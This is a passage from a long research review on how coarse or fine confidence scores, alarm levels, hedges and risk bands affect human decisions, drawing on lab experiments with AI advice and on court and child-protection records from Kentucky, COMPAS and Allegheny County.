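The graded alarm led to fewer wrong decisions only when participants couldn't inspect. When they could, both groups made equally few because they inspected nearly everything doubtful. The graded alarm improved performance on the ordering task in both conditions, and accounted for about 11% of the variation in orders that the other factors left unexplained, a moderate effect. When inspection was available, orders probably improved because participants trusted the red alarms enough to skip some checks. In a block of 100 containers with 68 alerts, the reported rates imply about 63 inspections with the plain alarm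 and 54 with the graded one.

When participants here could not inspect, the alarm was their only evidence, so a grade informed the decision itself. When they could, the grade mainly helped them see where to save effort. Neither benefit was available in the dot task, because participants saw every image themselves and had no other use for the time.

Other experiments weaken the case for an attention benefit. In four dissertation experiments on cockpit traffic displays, Colcombe compared two-level and three-level alerts while people also did a tracking or memory task. People did worse on the other task when the alarms gave more false alerts, and adding a third level didn't reduce that decline. Wiczorek and Manzey object that a similar study by Wickens and Colcombe graded alerts by the distance between aircraft, which indicates urgency more than the chance that an alert is right.

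### Two, three, four or more levels

In 1991 Shurtleff tested how many levels an aid needs by having people identify polygons as friends or foes with a yes-or-no aid or with one that had four, six or eight levels. People did better with four and with eight levels than with the yes-or-no aid, but none of the three graded aids was better than another. If the cutoff is in the right place, most of the benefit comes from the first few levels, as the calculation for the dot task would suggest.

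The Berlin laboratory later tested the placement of the cut directly, again with 60 people in the chemical plant, but this time without inspection. The researchers made 30% of the containers faulty, gave every alarm system the same d′ of 1.7, and varied only where the cuts fell.

| Alarm system | Share of alerts that were right, by level |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no, sensitive | 43% |
| Three levels | Warning 29%, alarm 88% |
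| Four levels | Low warning 18%, high warning 50%, alarm 88% |
| Yes-or-no, cautious | 69% |

Participants first worked through 100 containers, hearing a sound after each mistake, and the researchers showed them how often each alarm level had been right. Over the next 100 containers, the cautious yes-or-no alarm produced significantly better discrimination than every other system. The four-level alarm was significantly better than the sensitive yes-or-no alarm, but the three-level alarm was not. The type of alarm explained about 70% of the variation in people's discrimination scores, a very large effect, but made no difference to the ordering task. Users of the cautious alarm also missed the fewest faults, even though that alarm missed more than the others.

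An ideal operator would have done equally well with three of the four systems. Repairing a good container and missing a bad one each lost the operator 2 points, so the best strategy was to repair a container when it was more than 50% likely to be bad. This meant repairing only on red with the three-level alarm and on every alert with the cautious alarm. With the four-level alarm, the high warnings were right half the time, so repairing or ignoring those containers would have made no difference. Each strategy leads to about 18 wrong decisions per 100 containers. The sensitive yes-or-no alarm would not have helped an ideal operator, because even its alerts were wrong more often than right.

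The differences therefore came from how people used the systems. All users of the cautious alarm followed it exactly and got identical scores. People with graded alarms had to decide for themselves which warnings to act on. Ten of the 14 users of the four-level alarm ignored the low warnings, and half of the group treated high warnings the same as alarms, in effect reducing four levels to two. Others acted on a share of the warnings that roughly matched how often the warnings were right. This produces more errors than ignoring them all when warnings are right 29% of the time, because someone who repairs on 29% of them gets 41% wrong, while someone who ignores them all gets 29% wrong.

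The cautious alarm's threshold, like the clerk's flag at 0.9, was right for everyone because all the participants faced the same penalties and had no evidence of their own.

### Pilots and soldiers

One simulator experiment tested more realistic aids, for pilots flying into icing conditions. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display, which described the icing, and nine had a command display, which told them what to do. Pilots with either display handled the ice better than those without an aid when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate, particularly with the command display. A flag such as "check this one" works like a command display, so an overseer may have less chance of noticing when it is wrong.

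A later icing experiment added a display of the neural network aid's current confidence in its ability to do the task and how that confidence had changed over time. Pilots who saw the display matched their trust to the aid's actual performance better than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. This supports giving operators information about the individual case, but it doesn't show how precise that information should be, because the comparison group had no case-by-case information.

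Soldiers often get only an overall reliability figure for an identification aid. In some combat-identification systems, a device on the rifle sends a signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. Someone who doesn't answer may be an enemy, or a friend whose transponder has failed. Experimenters have therefore told participants how reliable the device is and measured whether their willingness to shoot changed accordingly. According to Bartlett and McCarley, a 2009 experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands was among several in which people shifted their standard of evidence in the right direction after a signal from the aid, but less than they should have. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson found a similarly small adjustment in 2011. Because the figure in such experiments describes the device in general, it can correct a person's average level of trust but can't distinguish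 a doubtful case from a clear one.

Showing people an automated system's confidence in individual cases doesn't always help either. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each task with help from an automated adviser. They used its advice more accurately when they could see more of how it worked, but showing them its confidence didn't improve their accuracy.

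### From the laboratory to the review queue

These experiments used students more often than trained professionals, in sessions of 45 minutes to two hours. An insurance clerk has years of claims to learn from, but usually finds out about a mistake late or never. People in the dot task saw "Correct!" or "Incorrect!" after every image and still made little use of the ratings, so it is doubtful that experience alone would teach a clerk with poorer feedback to use them better.

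The laboratory aids also had advantages that many AI systems lack. Bartlett and McCarley generated their aid's ratings from a formula, so each rating corresponded to an exact probability. The confidence that language models state is often too high, so an overseer loses less information by ignoring it. The aid's errors in the dot task were also independent of the participant's, because the aid drew its evidence at random and not from the dots. A clerk and a claims model usually read the same file, so the best accuracy they can reach together is lower than a formula that assumes independent errors would give.

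Errors are often much rarer in real review work than in the Berlin experiment, where 30% of the containers were faulty. If only 2% had been faulty, the sensitive alarm would have been right about 3% of the time instead of 43%, and even the red level of the three-level alarm would have been right only 26% of the time instead of 88%. A label such as "high risk" would then mostly mark outputs that are fine, and operators would probably start ignoring it after many false alarms.

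The closest parallel to the clerk is the participant who could inspect a container before repairing it. Graded alarms helped these participants by letting them skip checks where the alarm was probably right, and two alert levels were enough to produce this gain. The clerk has more to gain, because opening a file takes ten minutes, while inspecting a container took a click. Software that sorts the claims before the clerk sees them could provide some of the same benefit without displaying a score. But inspecting a container always revealed the truth, while a clerk who opens a file can still miss the error, and one who skips it because of a high score may never learn that the score was wrong.

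## Experiments with AI advice shown as percentages, labels and words

The operators in the alarm experiments responded to the same kind of signal repeatedly. People who work with AI systems more often read an answer, such as a diagnosis or a solution to a problem, along with some sign of how likely it is to be right. In a typical experiment of this kind, participants answer a question, see an AI system's answer and its confidence, and may then change their own answer. Most participants are members of the public, and the "AI system" is often a script, so the researchers can decide in advance when it will be wrong.

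### Whether showing confidence helps at all

In an early experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), participants tended to trust advice with a confidence score above 80% and to doubt advice with a score below 60%, according to Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. But Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, note that participants' better-judged trust did not make their decisions more accurate. This can happen because a low score helps only if people have a better source of judgment to turn to. Someone who is right 60% of the time on their own gains nothing by ignoring advice that is right 65% of the time.

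Fregosi and colleagues tested what happens when an AI adviser's confidence is misleading. They gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. The adviser was scripted to be right on ten of them, while people in a pilot study had solved only about 26% alone. It described itself as highly, moderately or slightly confident. On eight puzzles it was highly confident when right and slightly confident when wrong. On seven puzzles this was reversed, and on the other five it was moderately confident.

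Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the adviser's confidence matched whether its answers were right, and by 2 points on puzzles where the confidence was reversed. Fregosi and colleagues call the first kind of confidence "calibrated", but it is closer to discrimination, because it separated the adviser's right answers from its wrong ones.

The participants mostly did what the labels suggested. An odds measure of how often people gave up a right answer in favour of wrong advice was 0.46 when the adviser was highly confident and 0.14 when it was slightly confident. A similar measure for keeping a wrong answer when the adviser had the right one was 0.53 with high confidence and 5.96 with low confidence. People also found highly confident advice more useful, and the level of confidence affected their ratings more than whether it fitted the answer.

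No group saw the advice without any confidence shown, so the experiment can't show that the labels were better than no labels. The fitting and reversed confidence also appeared on different puzzles in a fixed order, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves. The 20 points and the 2 points are best read as the effects of labels that are always right and always wrong, respectively. A real AI system's labels are somewhere in between.

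### Warning people about a bad score

In a second experiment, with another 126 people and the same city photographs, Li and colleagues tried to keep people from following a misleading score by telling them it was misleading. The assistant's displayed confidence was again ten points too low, accurate or ten points too high on average. This time the researchers told participants whether the assistant was overconfident, underconfident or neither. They also gave feedback after each practice photograph and a summary of the assistant's performance at the end of practice.

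The warnings raised the share of people who recognised the problem from 29% to 76% in the underconfident group and from 26% to 74% in the overconfident group. People with the overconfident assistant also accepted less of its wrong advice. But their average rating of trust in its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4, although it was as accurate as before. They then rejected more of its good advice, and their final results did not significantly improve. Trust in the well-calibrated assistant hardly changed.

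Participants only needed to subtract about ten points from each score and otherwise trust the assistant as before. Instead, they seem to have treated the inflated scores as evidence against the whole system. A developer who knows that scores run ten points high should therefore correct them before anyone sees them. An on-screen warning that the scores are unreliable could do more harm than the error itself.

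### Labels against percentages

Warren and colleagues ran the largest comparison of formats, with 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least once a month. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer came with a high- or low-confidence label, the same information in a speech bubble, a percentage, source icons, source icons with confident or doubtful wording, or nothing extra. Participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales, learned whether its answer was right, and rated it again.

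People reported slightly more trust when they saw labels than when they saw percentages, a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, then about 54% of the time a random person who saw the label would report more trust than one who saw the percentage. No two formats differed reliably in how accurate people thought the answer was.

This is weak evidence about precision, because the percentage was only ever 85% or 30%. Participants therefore saw one of two values, whether as percentages or as "high" and "low". A finer scale is mainly useful for distinguishing cases such as 85% and 95%, which this experiment did not include. The small gap in trust may exist because "85%" implies a 15% chance of error, while "high confidence" leaves readers to guess how high.

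More trust also does not mean better decisions. The participants made no decisions, and the researchers paired high and low confidence with both right and wrong answers, so a confident answer deserved no more trust than a doubtful one. Participants did not react strongly to the confidence level either. Across all the formats that showed confidence, they rated accuracy at 3.77 on average for high confidence and 3.62 for low, even though "30%", taken literally, means the answer is probably wrong.

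Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the differences between formats disappeared. Among those who had been shown confidence in any form, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong. Trust fell most after confident mistakes. A person who regularly finds out about errors will probably judge the system by them, whatever the display looks like. The insurance clerk, who finds out late or never, has to depend more on the display.

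People's stated preferences contradict the trust ratings. Most of the eight chatbot users Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact. Some thought "high confidence" was enough for a simple question but wanted a number for a question about their health. Others found percentages vague because nothing explained what they measured. In a separate survey of 1,000 users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about medical advice, but asking it for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer.

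### Percentages against frequencies

Cao and colleagues did measure decisions, though with only 50 people. The participants had no training in skin cancer diagnosis beyond a short lesson. They judged 15 photographs of skin lesions, three of which showed melanoma, and then saw the answer of an image classifier that was right on 12 of them. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays:

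- the classifier's answer with no confidence;
- its raw confidence as a percentage, for example 82;
- a recalibrated percentage, which for the same image was 72;
- the recalibrated figure as a frequency, which stated that in 100 similar samples the AI would call 72 benign, of which 51 would be benign.

When participants disagreed with the classifier, those who saw frequencies were more likely to switch to its answer the higher its confidence was. In the two percentage groups, switching had no detectable relation to the classifier's confidence, just as in the group that couldn't see it. Frequencies also seemed to limit false certainty. When a participant and the classifier agreed on a wrong answer, the participant's own confidence rose by an average of 13 points with no confidence display and 10 points with raw percentages, but fell by 2.5 points with frequencies.

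However, the frequency is worded oddly because it uses the 72% twice, once for how often the AI would call such a sample benign and again for how often it would then be right. A careful reader could conclude that the chance of a benign lesion is 51 in 100. Participants didn't report finding the frequencies easier to understand than the percentages. They may have been more cautious with the frequencies because the sentence was long or because it explicitly mentioned wrong answers. A designer who wants that caution could test a simpler sentence, such as "about 7 in 10 answers like this one are right", which is still a frequency but uses a coarser number.

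None of the confidence displays prevented over-reliance. When the classifier was wrong, participants who had started with the right answer switched to the wrong one in 44% of cases with no confidence display, 50% with raw percentages, 61% with recalibrated percentages and 57% with frequencies. Overall, participants were right 53% of the time alone and 67% with advice, compared with 80% for the classifier.

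Cao and colleagues also found no significant benefit from recalibrating the percentages, which changed them by about eight points on average. But in Li and colleagues' first experiment, a ten-point change in average confidence clearly changed how much advice people adopted. That experiment gives better evidence because it had 42 people in each group, compared with about a dozen in Cao and colleagues' study. It suggests that people do respond to differences of this size even if they can't tell that a score is wrong. Cao and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that a display can round scores to the nearest ten, which moves them by five points at most, without affecting people's decisions.

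### Advice and doubt in words

Percentages and labels describe confidence without giving reasons for it. *Are numerical or verbal explanations of AI the key to appropriate user reliance* (Papenkordt, Ngonga Ngomo and Thommes, 2025) compared numerical information, such as a measure of certainty, with verbal explanations like those a language model writes. The 441 participants were non-experts who worked with a classification algorithm on a highly uncertain task.

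Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy. The numbers helped people spot doubtful cases and errors, but people relied on the advice much less than the stated certainty justified, as in the dot task, where people also gave an aid's evidence too little weight. Verbal explanations led people to rely on the advice more, including when it was wrong, and those who saw both kinds were the most inclined to trust the system blindly. Because a verbal explanation includes arguments as well as a level of confidence, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if "87%" were replaced with "likely".

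Researchers have tested wording more directly with hedges, phrases that a language model can put before its answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that were hard to look up. Most participants saw answers from an invented AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight, and everyone could use any other source. Half of the answers began with a first-person hedge for some participants, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and with an impersonal one for others, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

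| Condition | Agreed with the AI's answer | Final answer right | Did their own web search | Willingness to use the system, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% | – |
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% | 3.25 |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% | 2.91 |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% | 3.36 |

Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine points, and their follow-up analysis suggests that this happened because people accepted fewer wrong answers. The effect of impersonal hedges was smaller and not statistically significant. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two hedged groups, though, so the experiment doesn't establish that "I'm not sure" works better than "it's not clear". When they compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, only the impersonal hedge significantly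 reduced agreement, from 85% to 71%.

The hedges gave no information about which answers were right, because the researchers attached them to right and wrong answers alike. They did this to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of how well the system's doubts matched its errors. The hedges helped because this system was wrong half the time and people agreed with it too readily, so almost anything that made them more careful would have improved their results. Hedging raised their accuracy to about what it would have been without the AI.

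The same hedges would do harm with a more accurate AI system. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time and a person is right 74% of the time without it. Each time a randomly placed hedge leads that person to do their own research instead, their chance of being right falls by 21 points. Hedging gives people two levels of confidence, and whether two are enough depends on whether the hedges appear on the doubtful answers. This is also why the high and low labels in the logic puzzles could add 20 points or only 2.

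### Scores that fit the overseer's own judgment

A score also has to fit with what the overseer already thinks. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez designed their card game to test whether people decide better when a score is aligned with their own confidence, meaning that outputs are right at least as often when both are higher. They recruited 703 people, about 400 of whom played in the main comparison.

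In each of 24 rounds, the player guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Players first saw 21 cards from the pile, said how confident they were that the drawn card was red, and guessed. The AI's estimate then appeared as a whole percentage, and players could change their guess. They gained a point for winning a round and lost one for losing, and each point was worth 12 pence at the end.

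The researchers varied the alignment by choosing which 21 cards to show. Suppose the AI's estimate is 54%, and half the 65-card piles that get this estimate have 26 red cards while the other half have 44. The estimate is calibrated because these piles have 35 red cards on average, which is 54%. In the badly aligned group, the game showed extra red cards from the piles with few red cards and extra black cards from the piles with many red cards. A player would feel surer of red exactly when red was less likely. In a second group the game exaggerated the difference between the piles, and in a third it picked cards without bias.

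For each group, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured the largest drop in the chance of red when neither confidence had gone down. It was 20 points in the badly aligned group, 10 in the second group and 6 in the third. When players' first guesses were not the best available, those in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 points more likely to end up with the best guess. But the researchers varied alignment by changing what players saw, so the groups also had different evidence of their own. Comparing players by whether their first guess was good reduces this problem but may not remove it.

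In a cleaner test, a fourth group saw the same misleading cards as the badly aligned group, but the researchers changed the AI's estimates to fit the players better. They recruited 302 other players for this, divided those players' stated confidence into four levels, sorted the AI's estimates into five bins at each level, and replaced each estimate with the actual average share of red cards in its bin. This reduced the worst reversal from 20 points to 12. The fourth group then made the best guess about two points more often than the badly aligned group. The evidence for this was very strong in rounds where their first guess had been the best one, and weak in the others.

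The original estimates could take 12 values, while the adjusted ones had at most five at each level of the player's confidence. Players did a little better with the adjusted estimates. This result shows that a coarser score can be better if the developer chooses its values using information about the person who will read it. It doesn't show that five values are as good as twelve, because the adjustment also changed the alignment. To use the method, an insurer would have to ask clerks for their own opinion before showing them the score, and record how often claims were wrong at each combination of opinion and score.

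### Where in the text the doubt appears

Researchers use "granularity" for the number of digits in a score, but also for how small a part of the answer each score covers. A language model's answer may contain ten claims, and a single score for the whole answer can't show which are less reliable. A display can show more precisely where the doubt lies by scoring each step of the reasoning or each word. Designers can choose the two kinds of granularity separately. For example, a display could mark one doubtful sentence with a plain red underline, or give the whole answer a score of 87.34%.

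Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three places to show an AI system's uncertainty, using 192 people and eight medical questions. The system was again right on half the questions. One group saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty. A third saw the model's less probable words on a darker red background and could hover over a word to see its exact figure. A fourth saw only the answer.

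| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 64.8% |

Both displays gave people more detail about the model's doubts, but neither made them more sceptical. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI significantly more often overall. Marking reasoning steps did not increase agreement, but it made people check less. They opened links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw only the answer, and ran fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram of reasoning steps may have persuaded people that they could judge the answer without outside sources.

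The three displays differed in more than location. The bar and the diagram showed the model's own stated confidence as percentages, while the word colours were based on the probability of each word. The displays also looked completely different. The researchers considered these differences unavoidable because developers produce each kind of score by a different method, but the differences make it impossible to tell whether people reacted to the location, the numbers or the visual design. Models are also often overconfident, so the marks may have been poor guides to the errors.

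### Varying only the number of levels

An experiment on what overseers lose from coarser scores would have to show one group exact scores, show another group the same scores grouped into ten, five or three levels, and record both groups' decisions on the same cases. The experiments above varied other things. Warren and colleagues compared two formats with two values each. Cao and colleagues compared percentages with frequencies that were about equally fine-grained. Papenkordt and colleagues replaced numbers with arguments, and Kim and colleagues varied whether an answer was hedged.

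The experiments by Dreyfuss and Hoong and by Agarwal and colleagues test this more directly, because they gave people either a full score or a coarser version of it. Only Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists did better with less detail. Their coarser score was divided at a point that suited their decision, so the result doesn't predict how a clerk would do with a different threshold or with the claimant's file open.

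### Why "no significant difference" is not "no cost"

A reader might take the many null results above to mean that the format of a score hardly matters. Experiments of this size can't show that. To compare the share of right decisions under two formats, researchers need roughly this many decisions for each format:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If a coarser display lowers accuracy from 75% to 73%, the bracket is 0.1875 + 0.1971 and the denominator is 0.0004, so researchers need about 7,500 decisions for each format. Detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many decisions.

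These decisions have to be independent, but several decisions by the same person usually aren't, since some people are better at the task than others. Villavicencio and colleagues allowed for this in planning their study by assuming a correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers. With eight answers each, that multiplies the required number of decisions by 1 + 7 × 0.2, or 2.4, so about 2,300 people would have to use each format. Their study had 48 people per display, enough by their calculation to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a right answer. If 66% of answers were right to begin with, that would be a rise to about 79% or a fall to about 49%.

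In their results, for example, people who saw the bar, the display most like an ordinary confidence score, were right 61.7% of the time, four points less often than people who saw no uncertainty. The difference was not significant. But with groups this small and the assumed correlation, the 95% margin of error is about ten points either way, so the bar's effect could be anything from a 14-point drop to a 6-point gain. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, people switched to wrong advice in 14 of 23 cases with recalibrated percentages and 8 of 18 cases with no confidence display. Even if each case is independent, those counts are compatible with the percentages making such mistakes anything from 14 points less common to 47 points more common.

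A two-point drop in accuracy would matter to an insurer. If each wrong decision costs $100, the drop costs $2 per claim, or $20,000 for every 10,000 claims. In the earlier calculation, rounding to tens cost a perfectly rational clerk only 25 cents per claim with $100 at stake, which is equivalent to a quarter of a percentage point in accuracy. An experiment that only counted right and wrong answers would need about 470,000 decisions per format to detect a loss that small. Experiments with a few hundred people can detect much larger changes in behaviour, such as people beginning to ignore the score or to accept everything marked "high".

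Some experimental designs need fewer decisions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez compared each guess with the best guess for that pile instead of with the card that came up, which removes the luck of the draw. Experimenters can also have each person use both formats on similar cases, so that differences in skill largely cancel out. To show that a coarse display is good enough, researchers should decide beforehand how large a loss of accuracy is acceptable and test whether the data rule out a larger one. With an accuracy of about 75% and an acceptable loss of two percentage points, this still takes about 7,400 independent decisions per format if the two formats are equally good. An insurer that handles thousands of claims a week could collect that many by giving different clerks different displays, as long as it later found out which decisions were wrong.

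## Records of courts and child-protection agencies that use banded scores

Most experiments with AI advice are too small to detect a modest loss from a coarser display. But courts and child-protection agencies keep records of many thousands of real decisions, including some by officials who saw an algorithm's score, either as a band such as "moderate risk" or as a number from 1 to 20. These scores estimate how likely something is to happen to a person or because of them, rather than how likely an output is to be correct, but the official is in a similar position to the insurance clerk.

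### Comparing people on either side of a line

Officials usually treat people marked "high risk" more strictly, and they may be right to, because those people are riskier on average. Comparing everyone marked "high" with everyone marked "moderate" therefore can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the risk.

Researchers use regression discontinuity to estimate how a label affects decisions. They recover the underlying score, which the official may never have seen, and compare people just below a cutoff with people just above it. If "high" starts at 14 points, people with 13 and 14 points are almost equally risky but get different labels. If decisions change suddenly between 13 and 14, the label probably caused the change.

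The method fails if something else changes at the cutoff, for example if staff who know where it is move some people across it. It also measures the effect only for people near the cutoff.

### Three labels for Kentucky judges

In Kentucky, a court employee called a pretrial officer phones a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, and the judge takes a few minutes to set the terms of release. The judge can demand money bail, a sum the defendant must post to get out, or waive it. Between March 2011 and June 2013, officers scored each defendant with a 12-question checklist. They told the judge whether the risk was "low" (0 to 5 points), "moderate" (6 to 13) or "high" (14 to 24), but did not report the number of points.

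A single point could change the label. A defendant with a pending case (7 points), a missed court date (2), past misdemeanour convictions (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scored 13 points and was labelled a "moderate" risk. If the officer couldn't verify that this person had enough money to live on, the total rose to 14 and the label changed to "high".

In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges waive money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. Judges could overrule the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reconstructed the point scores in about 131,000 cases and measured how much more often judges waived money bail just below each cutoff between risk levels than just above it.

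| Cut | What changes at the cut | Jump before the law | Jump after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 5 and 6 points | "Low" becomes "moderate" | 7.9 percentage points | 9.9 percentage points |
| Between 13 and 14 points | "Moderate" becomes "high", more defendants have a felony conviction and, after the law, the recommendation disappears | 6.5 percentage points | 12.7 percentage points |

After the law took effect, judges waived money bail for only 16% of defendants with 14 points, so the gap of 12.7 percentage points is large. But the "high" label didn't cause all of it, because the share of defendants with an earlier felony conviction also rose at the same cutoff, from about 40% to 60%, and judges knew about convictions.

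Albright separated the causes by comparing the jump before and after the law. The label and the convictions were present in both periods, so the 6.2-percentage-point growth in the jump should be the effect of the recommendation. But officers didn't have to mention the risk level before the law, and the smaller jump at the lower cut suggests that judges used it in about 80% of cases then. Allowing for that, the recommendation accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 of the 12.7 percentage points.

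Albright's equations do not determine how much the "high" label, the felony convictions and the recommendation each contributed. If the convictions made no difference to judges, the label accounts for 8.1 percentage points and the recommendation for 4.6. If the label made no difference, the convictions account for 6.5 and the recommendation for 6.2. The estimates from before the law are also much less certain because they use less than three months of cases.

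The label's effect is easier to isolate at the cutoff between 5 and 6 points, because the recommendation was the same on both sides. Of every 100 defendants just above the cutoff, about ten had to post money because the officer said "moderate" instead of "low".

### What the wrong side of the line cost

A defendant who can't pay bail stays in jail without a conviction. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes Keith White, whom police arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. A judge set bail at $7,500, which White couldn't pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. His case came after the period that Albright studied, and McKay doesn't give White's risk level, so the case illustrates the effect of money bail but not of a risk label. McKay adds that people can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and that people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

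Some defendants who have to post money bail can pay it and leave jail. Albright found that judges waived money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants about 15 percentage points more often after the law, but the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for these defendants rose only from 63% to 67%. Many of the defendants who benefited from the law could probably have paid. For most people near a cutoff, the label may therefore have determined whether they paid for their release, and for only a minority whether they were released at all.

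In an earlier paper on Kentucky, Albright found that judges overruled low and moderate risk levels more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same level, and that judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely. Both patterns widened the racial gap in who stayed in jail.

### COMPAS

The best-known risk tool in American courts is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. According to *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), the tool combines criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of delinquency in a regression model and converts the result to a score from 1 to 10. COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so the score predicts arrests rather than crimes. The software also groups these scores into low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) and high (8 to 10).

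The economist Bo Cowgill compared defendants on either side of these cuts in a 2018 working paper, using Florida records collected by the news organisation ProPublica. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) describes the result as "a non-trivial effect" but notes that it is unclear how much judges use such scores when they set bail, and that Cowgill may not have corrected an error in how ProPublica processed the data. Albright cites Cowgill's paper as evidence that labels affect criminal proceedings. Neither account gives the size of the jump, so the COMPAS evidence supports an effect in the same direction as Kentucky's but doesn't show how large it is.

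### A score from 1 to 20 in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses a finer scale. When someone calls its hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether to send a social worker to investigate. Since August 2016, the screener has also seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on the family's records with public services, including child welfare, the courts and behavioural health care.

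The first version of the tool used one model to predict whether a court would remove the child from home and another to predict whether someone would report the child again. It sorted the predicted probabilities into 20 groups of equal size, with 20 as the top 5%, and showed the highest number that any child in the family received from either model. The number is therefore a rank, so a screener who sees 20 knows that the family is near the top of the list, but not whether the predicted chance of removal is 20% or 60%.

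The county had a special rule for scores at the top of the scale. If any child had a removal score of 18 or more, the screen showed "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A family's displayed score could reach 18 without triggering the rule if it came from the model that predicted another report.

Some time after launch, the county discovered that database queries had wrongly been returning zeros for some of the model's inputs, so a family with a long record could be scored as if it had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that screeners should have seen and compared them with the scores shown. Most were equal or close, but some fell on the wrong side of the rule. The data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 on which the screener had a choice.

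Screeners investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, probably because the county had a fixed number of social workers, but the tool changed which families they chose. The share investigated rose from 58% to 71% among families whose correct score made an investigation "mandatory", and fell among families with low and moderate scores.

But screeners didn't follow the tool blindly. They investigated 66% of the families marked "mandatory" and got a supervisor to agree to drop the rest. Among families marked "mandatory" by mistake, they investigated 57%. They also caught scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. The social workers' findings supported these decisions. Of the families investigated in that range, more than half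 of those with scores that were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

Families who should have had the "mandatory" label were investigated about equally often with and without it, but this does not show that the label had little effect, because the glitch did not affect families at random. It lowered scores most for families with long records, which screeners could still read in the county's system. Screeners may have investigated some families because of history the model had missed, and might have investigated them even more often if the label had appeared.

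The 57% figure has a similar weakness. Social workers visited every wrongly marked family that screeners investigated, but many of these families had fairly high correct scores and might have been visited anyway. Comparing families with removal scores of 17 and 18 would give a better estimate of the rule's effect, but De-Arteaga and colleagues did not report that comparison.

The screeners may have caught so many errors because they had learned to judge reports before the tool existed, heard the calls themselves, and had direct access to the underlying records. People hired later, who have only worked with a score, may be worse at noticing a wrong one. The tool also didn't explain its scores. An explanation could have exposed the zeros, or it could have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to look at the records.

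### A randomized trial

The Allegheny study compared periods before and after the tool arrived, so other changes in the county could have contributed to the results. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) avoided this problem by randomizing which decisions came with an algorithm's support, in an agency where teams decide which reports to investigate. An entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their trials in advance, appears to describe the same study. In the main version it describes, the teams saw a score from 1 to 20, where 20 marked the 5% of children with the highest risk of removal from home within two years.

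Access to the tool reduced child injuries by 29%. It also reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children and hospital visits related to maltreatment, especially in disadvantaged groups. Workers examined other information more carefully when the algorithm drew attention to it. The graded alarms in the chemical-plant experiments similarly helped people decide where to look.

This trial is the strongest evidence that a coarse score can help in real decisions, because it measured what happened to the children, not just what the workers decided. But the comparison group saw no score, so the trial can't show whether an exact probability would have prevented more injuries, or whether a score from 1 to 4 would have prevented as many.

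### Cliffs and policies

A sudden change in treatment at the edge of a band is not in itself a sign of harm, though critics of bands can cite Kentucky, where a one-point difference on a checklist changed how a judge treated two nearly identical people. The clerk with exact scores and a threshold of 0.9 also treats a claim scored 0.899 differently from one scored 0.901, because any choice between two actions has a cutoff somewhere. A band does harm when its cutoff is in the wrong place for the person deciding, and in theory a cutoff exactly at that person's threshold does none.

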